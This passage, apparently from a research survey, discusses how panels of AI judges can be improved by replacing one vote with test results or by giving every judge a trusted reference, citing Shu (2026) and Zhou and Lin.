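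Another option is to give the panel a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one judge's vote on code with the result of running tests on it. The panel's effective number of votes did not measurably change, but its decisions improved where the vote was close, because replacing one vote can only reverse a majority of one. If all nine judges on a panel accept a faulty program, replacing one vote with a failed test still leaves eight votes to accept it.

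Zhou and Lin avoid this limit by giving the evidence to every judge. In their tests, three models that had unanimously accepted false claims unanimously accepted none once they could see a trusted reference. Their procedure first measures, on labelled examples, how often the judges miss the same false claims. If this happens too often, the panel uses a reference to check every claim it was about to accept, including those on which all the judges agreed. With references from an ordinary search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than without references, but it also rejected more true ones.
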